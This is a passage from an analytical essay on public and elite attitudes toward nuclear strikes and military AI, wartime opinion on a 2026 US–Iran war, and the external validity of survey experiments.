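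Kertzer also found that elites and citizens had similar attitudes on foreign policy once he controlled for demographics. Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that many gaps in attitudes are due to "basic compositional differences" and not to elites' expertise. Legislators and senior officers are older, more often male and better educated than the population, and people with those traits may hold different views whether or not they govern.

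A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates would support a certain strike, whether or not they are legislators. If 35% of the public and 90% of legislators have degrees, 43% of the public and 32% of legislators will support it. Education would account for the entire 11-point gap. Kertzer's "many" is not a percentage, so we can't say what share, if any, of the gap on nuclear weapons demographics explain.

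His main result is also compatible with a large gap between leaders and the public, because it concerns changes in support rather than the level of support. If the threat of heavy casualties raised support for a strike from 30% to 50% among citizens and from 10% to 30% among leaders, the treatment effect would be 20 points in both groups, but leaders would still be much more restrained with or without the threat.

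### Nuclear weapons

Baseline support for using nuclear weapons seems to be lower among elites than among the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, ran parallel experiments on the American public before and after the war in Ukraine began, and on American military officers and strategists after it began. The public was willing to support nuclear use, while the officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant.

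Schwartz and Horowitz also cite surveys of German and British legislators as finding relatively large gaps between elites and the public. The German survey, Smetana and Onderco's *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (2022), asked citizens and parliamentarians about nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps nuclear weapons in allied countries. Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, so its legislators were judging a decision they would never make alone.

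Logan attributes the American gap to knowledge and salience, because most citizens know little about nuclear weapons and rarely think about them. Citizens who knew more, or cared more about the issue, were less likely to support nuclear use, as the elites were. Logan gives expertise a larger role than Kertzer does. Logan couldn't assign knowledge at random, so the well-informed citizens may have differed in other ways too. But Koch and Wells randomly assigned vivid information about a nuclear attack, and it reduced Americans' support. Knowledge probably accounts for part of the gap, at least on nuclear weapons.

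### Moral or strategic restraint?

Cold War games provide rare evidence of how senior officials deliberate. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records of American games that included scenarios of possible nuclear war. The players held back from using nuclear weapons, partly because they feared nuclear retaliation. They also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

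Two of these reasons are clearly strategic and depend on circumstances. An enemy without nuclear weapons can't retaliate in kind, and conventional weapons may fail. Many of the citizens in *Atomic Aversion* also had practical objections.

Concern for reputation is harder to classify. A leader who holds back for fear of condemnation is making a calculation, but the condemnation depends on other people believing that nuclear use is wrong. Even a leader with no scruples could be restrained this way, though the restraint would weaken if allies and voters stopped objecting.

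*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Pauly, describes this restraint as a "taboo." The restraint in the games is a taboo only in Tannenwald's looser sense, not an unconditional prohibition.

Records of what people said can also hide moral motives. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines political-military games in the 1950s at RAND, an American research institute. Many of the men there had fled or lived through the horrors of the Second World War, and many did not take nuclear war lightly. Someone with such memories might have opposed a strike out of horror but told colleagues that it wouldn't work, because that argument was more likely to persuade them. The archives therefore show that American strategists mostly gave strategic reasons, but not whether they also had moral ones.

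In 2023 Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer reported on a series of war games with military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. Some groups could exploit a cyber vulnerability in the enemy's nuclear command system, which gave them a way to interfere with retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

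At least 79% of these groups therefore did not launch, even with an advantage that might have weakened the enemy's response. They seem more restrained than the public was in the Iran scenario, where support reached about half. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the exploit might not have worked, so fear of retaliation could explain much of the difference. A launch by one group in ten, or one in five, is also worrying because a single nuclear attack could start a much larger war.

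Games may also exaggerate the willingness to launch nuclear weapons. *Politically unthinkable*, an article on Cold War scenarios, examines why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in war since 1945. It argues that designers should include the political difficulties that leaders face in real crises. Unlike leaders, players don't have to justify a launch to a cabinet, allies or protesters.

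### What officers think of military AI

Lushenko's experiment was a conjoint, run in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose ranks the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine versions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. After each one, they rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. The versions varied nine features, and these are some of the effects:

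| Change in the AI or its use | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| From at most 2 civilian deaths to the highest number | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From control shared with humans to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

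Civilian deaths changed officers' trust over three times as much as full autonomy did. The size of that gap depends on the options that Lushenko offered, since one officer's comment mentions versions with 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties. Still, the officers plainly didn't judge the technology by military success alone. One was prepared to accept civilian deaths if the system saved "at least as many US soldiers", a much stricter ratio than the five civilians per soldier that most Americans accepted in the 2015 Iran survey. (That was one officer's comment, of course, and not the result of a vote.)

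Lushenko concludes that officers don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely. The officers' comments support this, and their trust fell by 0.12 when fully autonomous systems carried out strikes. But their average trust in full autonomy was 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 0.68 for shared control. The 0.59 average includes harmless tasks such as relaying messages, so it doesn't show that officers trust machines to kill. Officers also trusted AI less when people operated it manually than when control was shared, so more human control didn't always increase their trust.

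Regulation raised officers' trust, whether the rules were international (0.67) or American (0.66). Their trust did not change if China, Russia or an ally had also adopted the technology. Officers seem to differ here from the public, whose support for autonomous weapons rises when rivals develop them.

But Lushenko measured trust, meaning a belief that the technology will perform reliably, while the studies of the public measured support. An officer could doubt that a weapon works and still want it because China has one. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. The lack of an effect on trust therefore doesn't show that officers would resist an arms race.

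The experiment also covers less than its title suggests. Lushenko presents it as a study of AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but the officers read about a technology that army forces used on the battlefield. He argues that attitudes carry over from one level to the other. He may be right, but an officer who trusts a drone to find a tank might not trust software to advise a president on escalation.

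Soldiers may want humans nearby when they are in danger. Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. This is consistent with Carpenter's 2013 survey, which found strong opposition to autonomous weapons among military personnel and veterans.

Lushenko did not put the same scenarios to civilians, so the results cannot show how large the gap between officers and the public is. The officers' priorities resemble those of the public in other studies, since both groups responded strongly to accuracy and civilian harm and were wary of lethal autonomy.

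### Legislators and automated nuclear launch

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed both groups about a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. The Soviet Union came close to building one during the Cold War. Its Dead Hand system used sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who still had to act.

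The two researchers wanted to know whether full automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Carrying out such a threat against another nuclear power would be close to suicidal, so an opponent may assume that a human leader is bluffing. A machine programmed to launch would do so regardless of the consequences.

Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. Russia's AI would launch automatically in only one of the scenario's two versions.

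In the first study, of 800 British citizens, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian launch by 12.3 points and the perceived risk of an accidental launch by over 13 points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%. A second study of about 1,060 citizens used milder wording that left out a sentence about a computer making the final decision. The effects on the threat's credibility and perceived accident risk remained, but the effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer significant.

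The MPs read the milder wording, along with a version in which Putin issued only a vague warning:

| Putin's threat | MPs' average estimate of the chance of a launch | Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 34.3% | 2.5 | – |
| Nuclear, not automated | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Nuclear, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

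Automation hardly changed the MPs' estimates of how likely a deliberate or accidental launch was. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain about a machine, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Either explanation is possible, but the difference rests on so few MPs that the experiment needs repeating.

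These experiments measured reactions to an enemy's system, so they don't show whether MPs would want one for Britain. The accident result is still a little troubling because MPs, unlike the public, did not see automation as a serious added danger. The researchers think MPs may have more faith in the testing such a system would undergo before entering service. If so, the risk of accidents, a common reason for keeping humans in control, is less persuasive to the people who would decide.

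### A second safeguard?

The case for elites as a second safeguard is strongest on nuclear use, where American officers and strategists are more reluctant than the public and the Cold War players held back. Evidence of a gap is weaker on other moral questions. Peace Research Center Prague's *Experimental research finds no elite-public gap in how human rights are weighed* summarizes four survey experiments on arms exports, which found no evidence that British and German parliamentarians weigh ethics against national benefits differently from citizens. Marshall's support for gas in 1945 shows that senior officers can even be less restrained than the public when they expect a weapon to save their troops.

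The evidence suggests that elites need stronger reasons than the public to accept a nuclear strike, but that many of them respond to the same kinds of reasons. Their restraint should therefore be most reliable when a war is going well. Elites' average restraint also offers limited reassurance where one person gives the order, because a president may be much more willing to strike than the typical officer.

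Leaders' restraint adds the most protection to the public's when the two fail in different wars. Suppose the public would accept a nuclear strike in half of all major wars and leaders in a fifth. If the two were unrelated, both would accept a strike in 10% of wars (0.5 × 0.2). If leaders were willing only when the public was too, both would accept one in 20%.

The second case is probably more accurate. Heavy losses and a failing conventional campaign shift both groups' views in the same direction. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) also reports that British MPs and British and American officials were more willing to endorse a first strike on Iran when told that the public favored it.

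## Can leaders change what the public will accept during a war?

Telling British MPs that the public favored a nuclear strike made them more willing to endorse one, but leaders also try to change public opinion. In June 1945, US Army planners thought that a "program of education" would overcome Americans' prejudice against poison gas. If such efforts can work, peacetime surveys are a poor guide to what people would accept in a war.

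### Two accounts of wartime opinion

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, officer or expert that people use to form their own opinion. John Zaller argues that most people know little about foreign policy and adopt the positions of politicians they trust, usually those in their own party. If so, the whole public should move towards the leaders' position when party leaders agree, and split along party lines when they disagree.

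Adam Berinsky applied this idea to America's wars and added that people can take a cue from a politician they dislike. A Democrat may oppose a war because a Republican president wants it, even if Democratic leaders say nothing. Berinsky accepts that major attacks such as Pearl Harbor affected support for wars, but he thinks support mostly followed the "ebb and flow of partisan and group-based political conflict" (quoted in MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War*).

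On the other account, people respond to the war itself. Mueller emphasized casualties, while Gelpi and his colleagues emphasized the prospect of victory. Both views imply that bad news should reduce support in every party, whether or not party leaders agree.

In this invented example, 40% of each group supports a war at first:

| What happens next | President's party (30% of the public) | Opposing party (30%) | Independents (40%) | Everyone |
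|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of both parties back the war | 55% | 55% | 45% | 51% |
| The president backs it and the other party opposes it | 55% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Soldiers die and the army makes no progress | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the second row, total support stays at 40% even though the leaders have changed many people's minds, so a poll that reported only the total would not show their influence.

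Real wars mix the two processes, because politicians interpret the news and bad news gives them a reason to break with the president. Leaders probably have the most influence in the first days, when the public knows little beyond what the government reports. Later, people can judge the war by its casualties and the price of fuel.

### The rally effect

A rally effect is a rise in public support for a leader at the start of a war or crisis. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher 2026), a University of Maryland review of American polls, lists the best-known cases. Jimmy Carter's approval rose 26 points after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George H. W. Bush's rose about 30 after the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. George W. Bush's approval rose 39 points to 90% after the September 11 attacks in 2001. About four in five of those who had not approved of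 him before the attacks now did (39 ÷ 49).

These cases are famous because the gains in approval were so large. Most American uses of force have changed the president's approval by a few points at most, and even large gains fade. Carter and George H. W. Bush both lost reelection within two years of their rallies.

Mueller expected presidential approval to rise after sudden, dramatic international events that directly involved the United States and its president. The American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 met that description, but Donald Trump's approval did not rise. It had been falling, leveled off at around 44% for a few months, and then fell again, so the strikes at most interrupted the decline.

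The strikes themselves were fairly popular. In a Reagan Institute survey, 60% of Americans supported them (83% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats), according to a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, *New Survey Reveals 60 Percent of Americans Approved of U.S. Strikes* (2025). People can evidently support an attack without thinking better of the president who ordered it.

The political scientist Richard Brody argued that rallies happen when opposition politicians stop criticizing the president, because the public then hears mostly favorable cues and approval rises. The rally of 2001 can't show whether he was right, because either the attack itself or politicians' unity behind the president could have raised approval.

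### Generals, presidents and lawyers

An experiment can separate the effect of a leader's opinion from the effect of events by telling only some respondents what the leader thinks. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp 2018) tested the influence of senior American officers' views this way in nearly 12,000 interviews. It found that officers can "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions, and that officers' opposition to a mission lowered support more than their endorsement raised it. With 3,000 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on a difference would be about 2.5 points, so experiments this large can detect effects too small to matter much in politics.

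A president may gain some support just by making the decision. Peace Science Digest reports that in Koch and Wells's two experiments, Americans were more likely to support a nuclear strike when the president made the decision than when they made it themselves. The summary suggests people were rallying behind the president. They may also just hold a president's choices to a lower standard than their own. That would fit the 2015 Iran experiment, in which some respondents approved of a strike they would not have chosen.

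The argument matters as well as the speaker. In the drone experiments, support for strikes fell when respondents read that the strikes were illegal, but it did not consistently fall when they read only that the strikes might be illegal. A government might therefore need only to find a few lawyers who make an attack's legality look disputed, rather than convince the public that the attack is legal.

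Horowitz found that claims of military necessity can raise support for autonomous weapons, and Carpenter and Montgomery found that a reminder about ethics can lower support for bombing an Iranian city.

We can't combine these results to predict how a public debate would end, because in a war the president's claims would compete with critics' claims, and people would listen to the speakers they trusted. Some endorsements also influence one party less than the other, as the UN Security Council's did with Republicans in the drone research.

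Logan describes public support for nuclear use as "alarmingly high and malleable". People with weak opinions are easier to persuade, but a government's critics can persuade them too.

### The missing rally of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. In June, the two sides signed a memorandum meant to end the war. But by early December, talks had stalled and both sides were still carrying out strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

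Trump's approval was 41% just before the attack and 39% on April 7, when he announced a ceasefire. By mid-August it was five points below its pre-war level. To match Carter's 26-point rally, Trump would have had to win over 44% of the people who did not approve of him (26 ÷ 59). Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026) calls the war unique among modern American wars because it had neither initial public support nor a rally.

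Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed polls from the first two months and found that support did not rally to a majority. A Fox News poll that began on the day of the attack found the public split 50–50, and most other early polls put support between 40% and 44%. After the first week, support was usually in the 30s. It was lower when questions used the word "war" than when they used "military action".

But a rally is a rise in support, and it need not produce a majority. The review covers only polls taken after the attack, so it can't show whether the attack itself raised support. Polls by YouGov suggest that it did:

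| Date in 2026 | Pollster and subject of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20–23 | YouGov, using force to attack Iran | 27% | 49% |
| March 2–8 | YouGov, using force to attack Iran | 38% | 47% |
| Early April | YouGov, the war with Iran | 34% | 53% |
| April 17–20 | YouGov, the war with Iran | 31% | 58% |
| July | Quinnipiac, the war with Iran | 30% | 60% |

YouGov (2026) found that 27% of Americans supported using force to attack Iran a week before the war, and 38% did in the first full week of fighting. The second survey had 1,133 respondents, and if the first was about as large, the margin of error on the 11-point rise is roughly 4 points. Opposition fell by only 2 points, so most of the new supporters had probably been undecided. Support for the war therefore seems to have rallied slightly, although support for the president did not.

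That gain soon disappeared. By mid-April, YouGov found 31% support, and opposition had grown by 11 points since early March. Ipsos' *How public opinion on the Iran war has evolved* describes support as mostly stable and attributes the growing opposition to undecided people making up their minds. Navigator Research's *Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High* (2026) reports that opposition reached 54% in August, a new high in the polls it covers. Hartig's *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular* (2026), written for Pew Research Center, reports that by October 65% disapproved of Trump's handling of the war and 33% approved.

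Support for the Vietnam War fell to its lowest point, 28%, in May 1971, according to Eichenberg's *Victory Has Many Friends* (2005). Support for the war in Iran came close to that low within five months. Small Wars Journal's *American Public Sours to Iran War [Much] Faster Than Vietnam* (2026) reports that people who disapproved of the decision to fight outnumbered those who approved by 30 points after six years of the Vietnam War, but after less than six months of the Iran war. Tens of thousands of Americans had died in Vietnam by 1971, far more than in Iran, so casualties can't explain why the Iran war was so unpopular so early.

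### Did Americans follow their leaders or the war?

The two accounts predict different patterns among the parties, and each fits a different stage of the war. The table shows net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against.

| Period and question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and just after the attack: using force to overthrow Iran's leadership | −52 to −64 | −17 to −27 | +39 to +50 |
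| April to July: whether going to war was the right decision | −77 to −84 | −42 to −52 | +56 to +46 |

In the first days of the war, support for it rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats and independents, as the elite-cue account predicts. But YouGov, which reported these shifts, asked about overthrowing Khamenei before the attack and about overthrowing the government afterwards, so the different wording may explain some of the change.

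YouGov found that net support fell by 7 to 10 points in every group between April and July, as one would expect if people were responding to the war. Each group had perhaps 450 people, so most of the shifts in the table are close to their margins of error. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than any single number.

Democrats' early opposition also supports Berinsky's version of the elite-cue account over Zaller's simpler one. Ramsay and Gallagher note that leading Democrats mostly demanded a vote in Congress and offered no Iran policy. Yet by early April, YouGov found that 84% of Democrats opposed the war and 9% supported it. Many of those opponents probably took their cue from Trump, rejecting the war because he backed it.

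Trump had much more influence over his own supporters. Republican support for overthrowing Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, rose from 44% to 78% after American forces captured him in January 2026. Some people would have been impressed by such a quick success under any president, so loyalty doesn't explain all of the 34-point rise. Still, a president who acts before explaining why can evidently win over much of his party.

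Bad news about the Iran war seems to have had much less effect on Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement than on other Republicans. Between April and July, net support for the decision to go to war slipped from +75 to +72 among MAGA Republicans, but dropped from +18 to −20 among the others. Each poll included only about 150 of these other Republicans, which would give a margin of error of around 20 points, so the 38-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

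Lange (2026), in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*, reports that after the November midterm elections, 71% of Americans wanted the new Democratic Congress to pass legislation ending the war. DeCamp (2026), in *Poll*, reports that 51% of Republicans wanted this too. People can want a war to end without regretting it. In July, 77% of MAGA Republicans called the war the right decision, and 48% wanted a deal to end it as soon as possible.

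### Why there was no rally

Ramsay and Gallagher think the public rejected the administration's case for war almost immediately. In the first ten days, 59% of registered voters said Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, and 62% said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons for attacking. Only 27% of Americans believed the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy. (According to the review's abstract, majorities thought diplomacy had not been exhausted, but only 39% said so, and a third were unsure.) The attack came as a surprise, so the administration had done little to prepare the public for it.

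These beliefs may result from opposition to the war as much as they cause it. In a CNN poll taken in the first two days of the war, 60% said that Trump had no clear plan for Iran, although hardly anyone could have known by then. Many were probably expressing their general opinion of him. The review finds signs of this in a March AP-NORC poll that asked how much people trusted Trump on nuclear weapons, the use of military force and relations with adversaries. The answers on all three were almost identical, with just over a quarter trusting him a great deal or quite a bit and more than half trusting him little or not at all.

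The press most often cited rising gas prices to explain opposition to the war. Among people who said local prices were going up a lot, 65% opposed the war, compared with 38% of those who saw a small rise, and the gap appeared in every party. But people who already opposed the war may have been quicker to notice the prices, and majorities had doubts about the war unrelated to fuel.

Low trust limits what a leader can persuade people to accept. During the war, Trump posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not make an agreement. In an ABC News and Washington Post poll, 75% of Americans reacted negatively to the post and 20% positively. In the same poll, 36% said that using force against Iran had been right, so at least 44% of the war's supporters did not react positively to the threat. People may have disliked the language or thought it would backfire, and their reaction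 to a post does not show whether they would support a strike. Still, the threat did not make the idea of mass destruction popular, even among many of the war's supporters.

### A war that follows an attack

Ipsos points out that the war in Iran had no "galvanizing event" like those that sustained support for earlier wars. After September 11, 90% of Americans supported attacking Afghanistan, and support took 13 years to drop below half.

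The fact that the United States started the war can't be the whole explanation. It also chose to strike Iran in 2025 and to invade Iraq in 2003, and most Americans supported both. The 2025 operation was much shorter than the Iran war. The invasion of Iraq, unlike the Iran war, followed months of public argument and a vote in Congress in which many leading Democrats backed the use of force.

An attack on the United States would remove most of the obstacles that Ramsay and Gallagher describe. Few people would doubt that the enemy was a threat or ask whether diplomacy had been given enough time, and opposition politicians would hesitate to criticize the president. Many Americans would also want revenge. The best-known experiments on nuclear use describe such a war, in which Iran attacks an American warship first. The lack of a rally in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how far Americans would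 follow a president after an attack.

A new rally might well be smaller than the one in 2001, because many people who distrust the president would suspect him of provoking the attack. But even a rally half as large as the one in 2001 would have raised Trump's approval from 41% to about 60%. A short rally could still matter, because a president can order a nuclear strike within minutes.

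## Do answers about imagined wars predict opinion in real ones?

Sagan and Valentino expected Americans to be more willing to bomb an Iranian city in a real war than in a survey about an imagined one, because no news story can recreate the anger and urgency of 1945. Carpenter and Montgomery expected them to be less willing in a real war, because generals and human rights groups would invoke the law. The two pairs disagree about external validity, the extent to which a study's result holds outside the study.

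In the 2015 survey on Iran, 56% supported a nuclear strike. In the 2024 survey, support rose with the number of American soldiers at stake. The 56% figure could be badly wrong for a real war even if support did rise with the number of soldiers at stake.

### What an imagined war leaves out

Most of the weaknesses of these experiments could bias support for a strike either way:

| Weakness | How it could make support too high | How it could make support too low |
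|---|---|---|
| Only two options | People who want to negotiate or withdraw have to pick one | In a real war, the better options may have failed already |
| Exact death tolls | The strike seems sure to save soldiers | The civilian deaths are impossible to overlook |
| No opposing voices | Nobody mentions the law or retaliation | Nobody argues for the strike |
| No fear or grief | Nobody sees the victims | Nobody has lost a friend or fears for a son |
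| Missing details | Readers may assume that an invasion would kill even more civilians | Readers may assume that a nuclear strike would kill more people than stated |

Offering only two options probably raises support for a strike. Carpenter and Montgomery found much less support when people could write whatever they liked. The choice of options matters too. A strike that would kill thousands can look like what *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* calls a "lesser evil" beside one that would kill millions. A government could exploit this in a real war by leaking a plan for a larger attack first.

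Polls about real wars can have the same problem. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, as compiled by the Jewish Virtual Library, 65% said the United States was winning the war in Iran, 34% said Iran was, and 1% didn't know. In July, the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll (2026) found that only 15% of Americans thought the United States was winning. The war may have gone worse in between, but a 50-point fall is hard to believe. The July poll probably offered other answers, such as that neither side was winning.

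The exact death tolls are also unrealistic. In one version of the 2024 scenario, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reports that a nuclear strike on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, would reduce expected American losses from 100 to zero. No general could honestly promise that. Suppose a strike would kill 100,000 civilians but had only a 50% chance of saving 40,000 soldiers. It would save 20,000 soldiers on average, so the number of civilians killed per soldier saved would be 5, double what it would be if the strike were certain to work.

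In a real war, people disagree about how long the fighting will last. In March 2026, 32% of Americans thought the war in Iran would go on for a year or more. By July, YouGov found that 46% expected at least another year.

But respondents also read exactly how many civilians would die, a number that a government at war would be unlikely to publicize. They therefore know more about the costs of a strike, as well as its benefits, than the public would in a real war.

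Survey experiments also show the information to every participant. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real events on the same subjects. The experiments changed people's attitudes, but two real government announcements had no detectable effect except among people exposed to them. If a fact raises support by 12 points among those who learn it, and only a quarter of the public learns it, overall support rises by 3 points. Nearly everyone would hear about a nuclear strike, but far fewer would learn how many soldiers the generals expected it to save.

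The lack of emotion in these experiments is their hardest weakness to assess. A reader of an invented news story has nothing to avenge, unlike the British who backed reprisals in 1941. But a real war could also arouse sympathy for enemy victims, and it could be as strong as the desire for revenge. In an experiment summarized by Peace Science Digest, vivid information about a nuclear attack lowered Americans' support for one. Which emotion prevails in a war may depend on whether the public mostly sees its own dead or the enemy's.

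The common worry that respondents will guess what the researchers hope to find and try to help them seems to be minor. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants the purpose of the experiment. Across five experimental designs and more than 12,000 participants, this did not change the treatment effects.

### Details that respondents supply themselves

A short story about an imagined war leaves a lot out, and readers fill the gaps with guesses. When different versions of the story lead to different guesses, researchers can't tell whether people are reacting to the changed detail itself or to something they inferred from it.

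Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe what an experiment needs to avoid this. Call the version of the story *Z* and a reader's beliefs about everything the researchers did not mean to change *B*. Two versions are information equivalent if

*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0)

for every reader. In other words, each person would imagine the same background whichever version they read. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because it makes the groups alike before they read the story, and the guesses come afterwards.

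Dafoe and colleagues' main example is whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy. In July 2015 they recruited 3,080 Americans online, who read about an unnamed country that would soon have a nuclear bomb. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. If the two versions had been otherwise equivalent, both groups should have given similar answers.

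The answers differed on all ten background questions. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian ally of the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, that may have been because they pictured an ally rather than because the country was a democracy.

The researchers tried three remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in general terms didn't help. Stating more details, such as whether the country was an ally, helped with those details and closely related ones but not with the rest. (Researchers can't just keep adding details either, because the story eventually becomes implausible.)

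The third remedy worked best. In it, a disgruntled officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. One group reads that the president dies and the army seizes power, the other that the bullet hits the president's shoulder and democracy survives. Since luck decides the outcome, respondents can infer little from it about whether the country is rich or friendly, and the two groups' beliefs about the country became much more alike. Respondents were still less willing to attack the democracy, which is consistent with the original conclusion.

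The same problem affects the Iran experiments. In the 2024 survey, some people read that a ground war would kill 100 Americans, and others read that it would kill 40,000. The second group could reasonably infer that the fighting would be much heavier and would kill many more Iranians too. Suppose that 20% of the first group and 60% of the second assumed that the ground war would kill more Iranians than the bomb, and that this assumption made a person 25 points more likely to choose the bomb. It would then account for 10 points (0.40 × 25) of the nearly 30-point rise in support, so about a third of what looks like concern for American soldiers would be concern about total deaths.

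Researchers could test this by varying the weather in the scenario. In one version, a storm would force the army to land on a heavily mined beach, while in the other, calm seas would let it land somewhere safer. The number of American deaths would then differ for a reason that has little to do with Iran's strength or the number of Iranians in danger.

Revenge is equally hard to isolate. In another experiment by some of the same researchers, Americans who read that China had shot down an American military plane also saw more hostile intent in China's actions. When the planes instead collided or narrowly missed each other, the groups did not differ in how hostile they thought China was. The attack on an American warship in the 2015 Iran story involves both harm and hostility, so we can't tell which made people want to punish Iran.

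### Does a more realistic story change the answers?

Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, reran the experiment from *Atomic Aversion* on 4,462 Americans in 2019. As in the original, support for a nuclear strike rose when the conventional alternative had a 45% chance of success instead of 90%. They also varied three other things:

- whether the survey stated outright that the scenario was hypothetical
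- whether the target was in Syria, Bolivia, an unnamed country or the invented country of Malaguay
- whether people read the original long news story or a shortened one

Only the length of the story affected the results. The nuclear weapon's advantage raised support less among people who read the long version. They were also worse at remembering how likely each attack was to succeed, which probably explains the difference. In a second experiment, on trade deals, irrelevant padding made no significant difference, but extra details relevant to the decision weakened the effect being tested.

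These results suggest that the effects would run in the same direction in a real war but would be smaller, because people would have far more to read and think about. The original study used the long story, so its published effect was the more conservative estimate.

The test of realism was weak, however, because nobody in the nuclear experiment read that the attack was really being planned. The experiment compared a scenario labeled as hypothetical with one that was obviously hypothetical without the label. In a third experiment, on immigration, some people did read that the situation was real, and this made no difference. But believing a news item about immigration policy is very different from having a brother in a war, and only surveys taken during wars can show how that affects people's answers.

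### What Ukrainians would accept to resist Russia

*At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) uses interviews with another 2,580 between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents entered their answers on tablets without the interviewer's involvement, which made unpopular answers easier to give.

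Each respondent in the later survey saw four pairs of strategies for continuing the war and chose one from each pair. The strategies differed in how much territory Ukraine would give up, whether it would end up fully independent, neutral or under a Russian-controlled government, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely Russia was to launch a nuclear strike. Half saw the same costs as people had in 2022, which covered the next three months and went up to 24,000 dead soldiers and a 15% nuclear risk. The other half saw costs for the next year, which went up to 160,000 dead soldiers and a 45% nuclear risk.

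| Result | July 2022 | Winter of 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government on the chance of choosing a strategy | −36 points | about −31 points |
| Effect of giving up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | about −12 points |
| Avoided a Russian-controlled government when one of the two strategies allowed it | 79% | 76% to 77% |
| Chose to keep all territory when neither strategy led to a Russian-controlled government | 72% | 65% |

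The costs mattered much less. When the two strategies led to different political or territorial outcomes, no cost changed the chance of choosing a strategy by as much as 6 percentage points. The effect of the highest nuclear risk was only 4 points larger when that risk was 45% than when it was 15%. Respondents still cared about deaths. When both strategies had the same outcome, they tried to choose the one with lower costs.

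The researchers found no sign that Ukrainians would tolerate more deaths for a better outcome, as they should if they were weighing costs against benefits. They conclude that Ukrainians reject Russian control categorically. Studies in Western countries, by contrast, have usually found that people weigh the costs and benefits of a war.

"At any cost" slightly overstates the finding. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government reports that 79% of the 2022 respondents opposed every option that led to a Russian-controlled government. But this kind of figure is an average over choices, and people with no fixed rule also sometimes choose against such a government. If a share *x* of respondents always avoided it and the rest chose at random, the average would be *x* + (1 − *x*) ÷ 2. Setting this equal to the later result of 0.76 gives *x* = 0.52, so that result is compatible with about half of respondents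 having an absolute rule.

Some respondents may also have doubted the numbers. The computer combined the features at random, so a strategy that ended in a Russian-controlled government could still carry a 45% risk of a Russian nuclear strike. Someone who found that absurd might have ignored the risk and looked only at the outcome.

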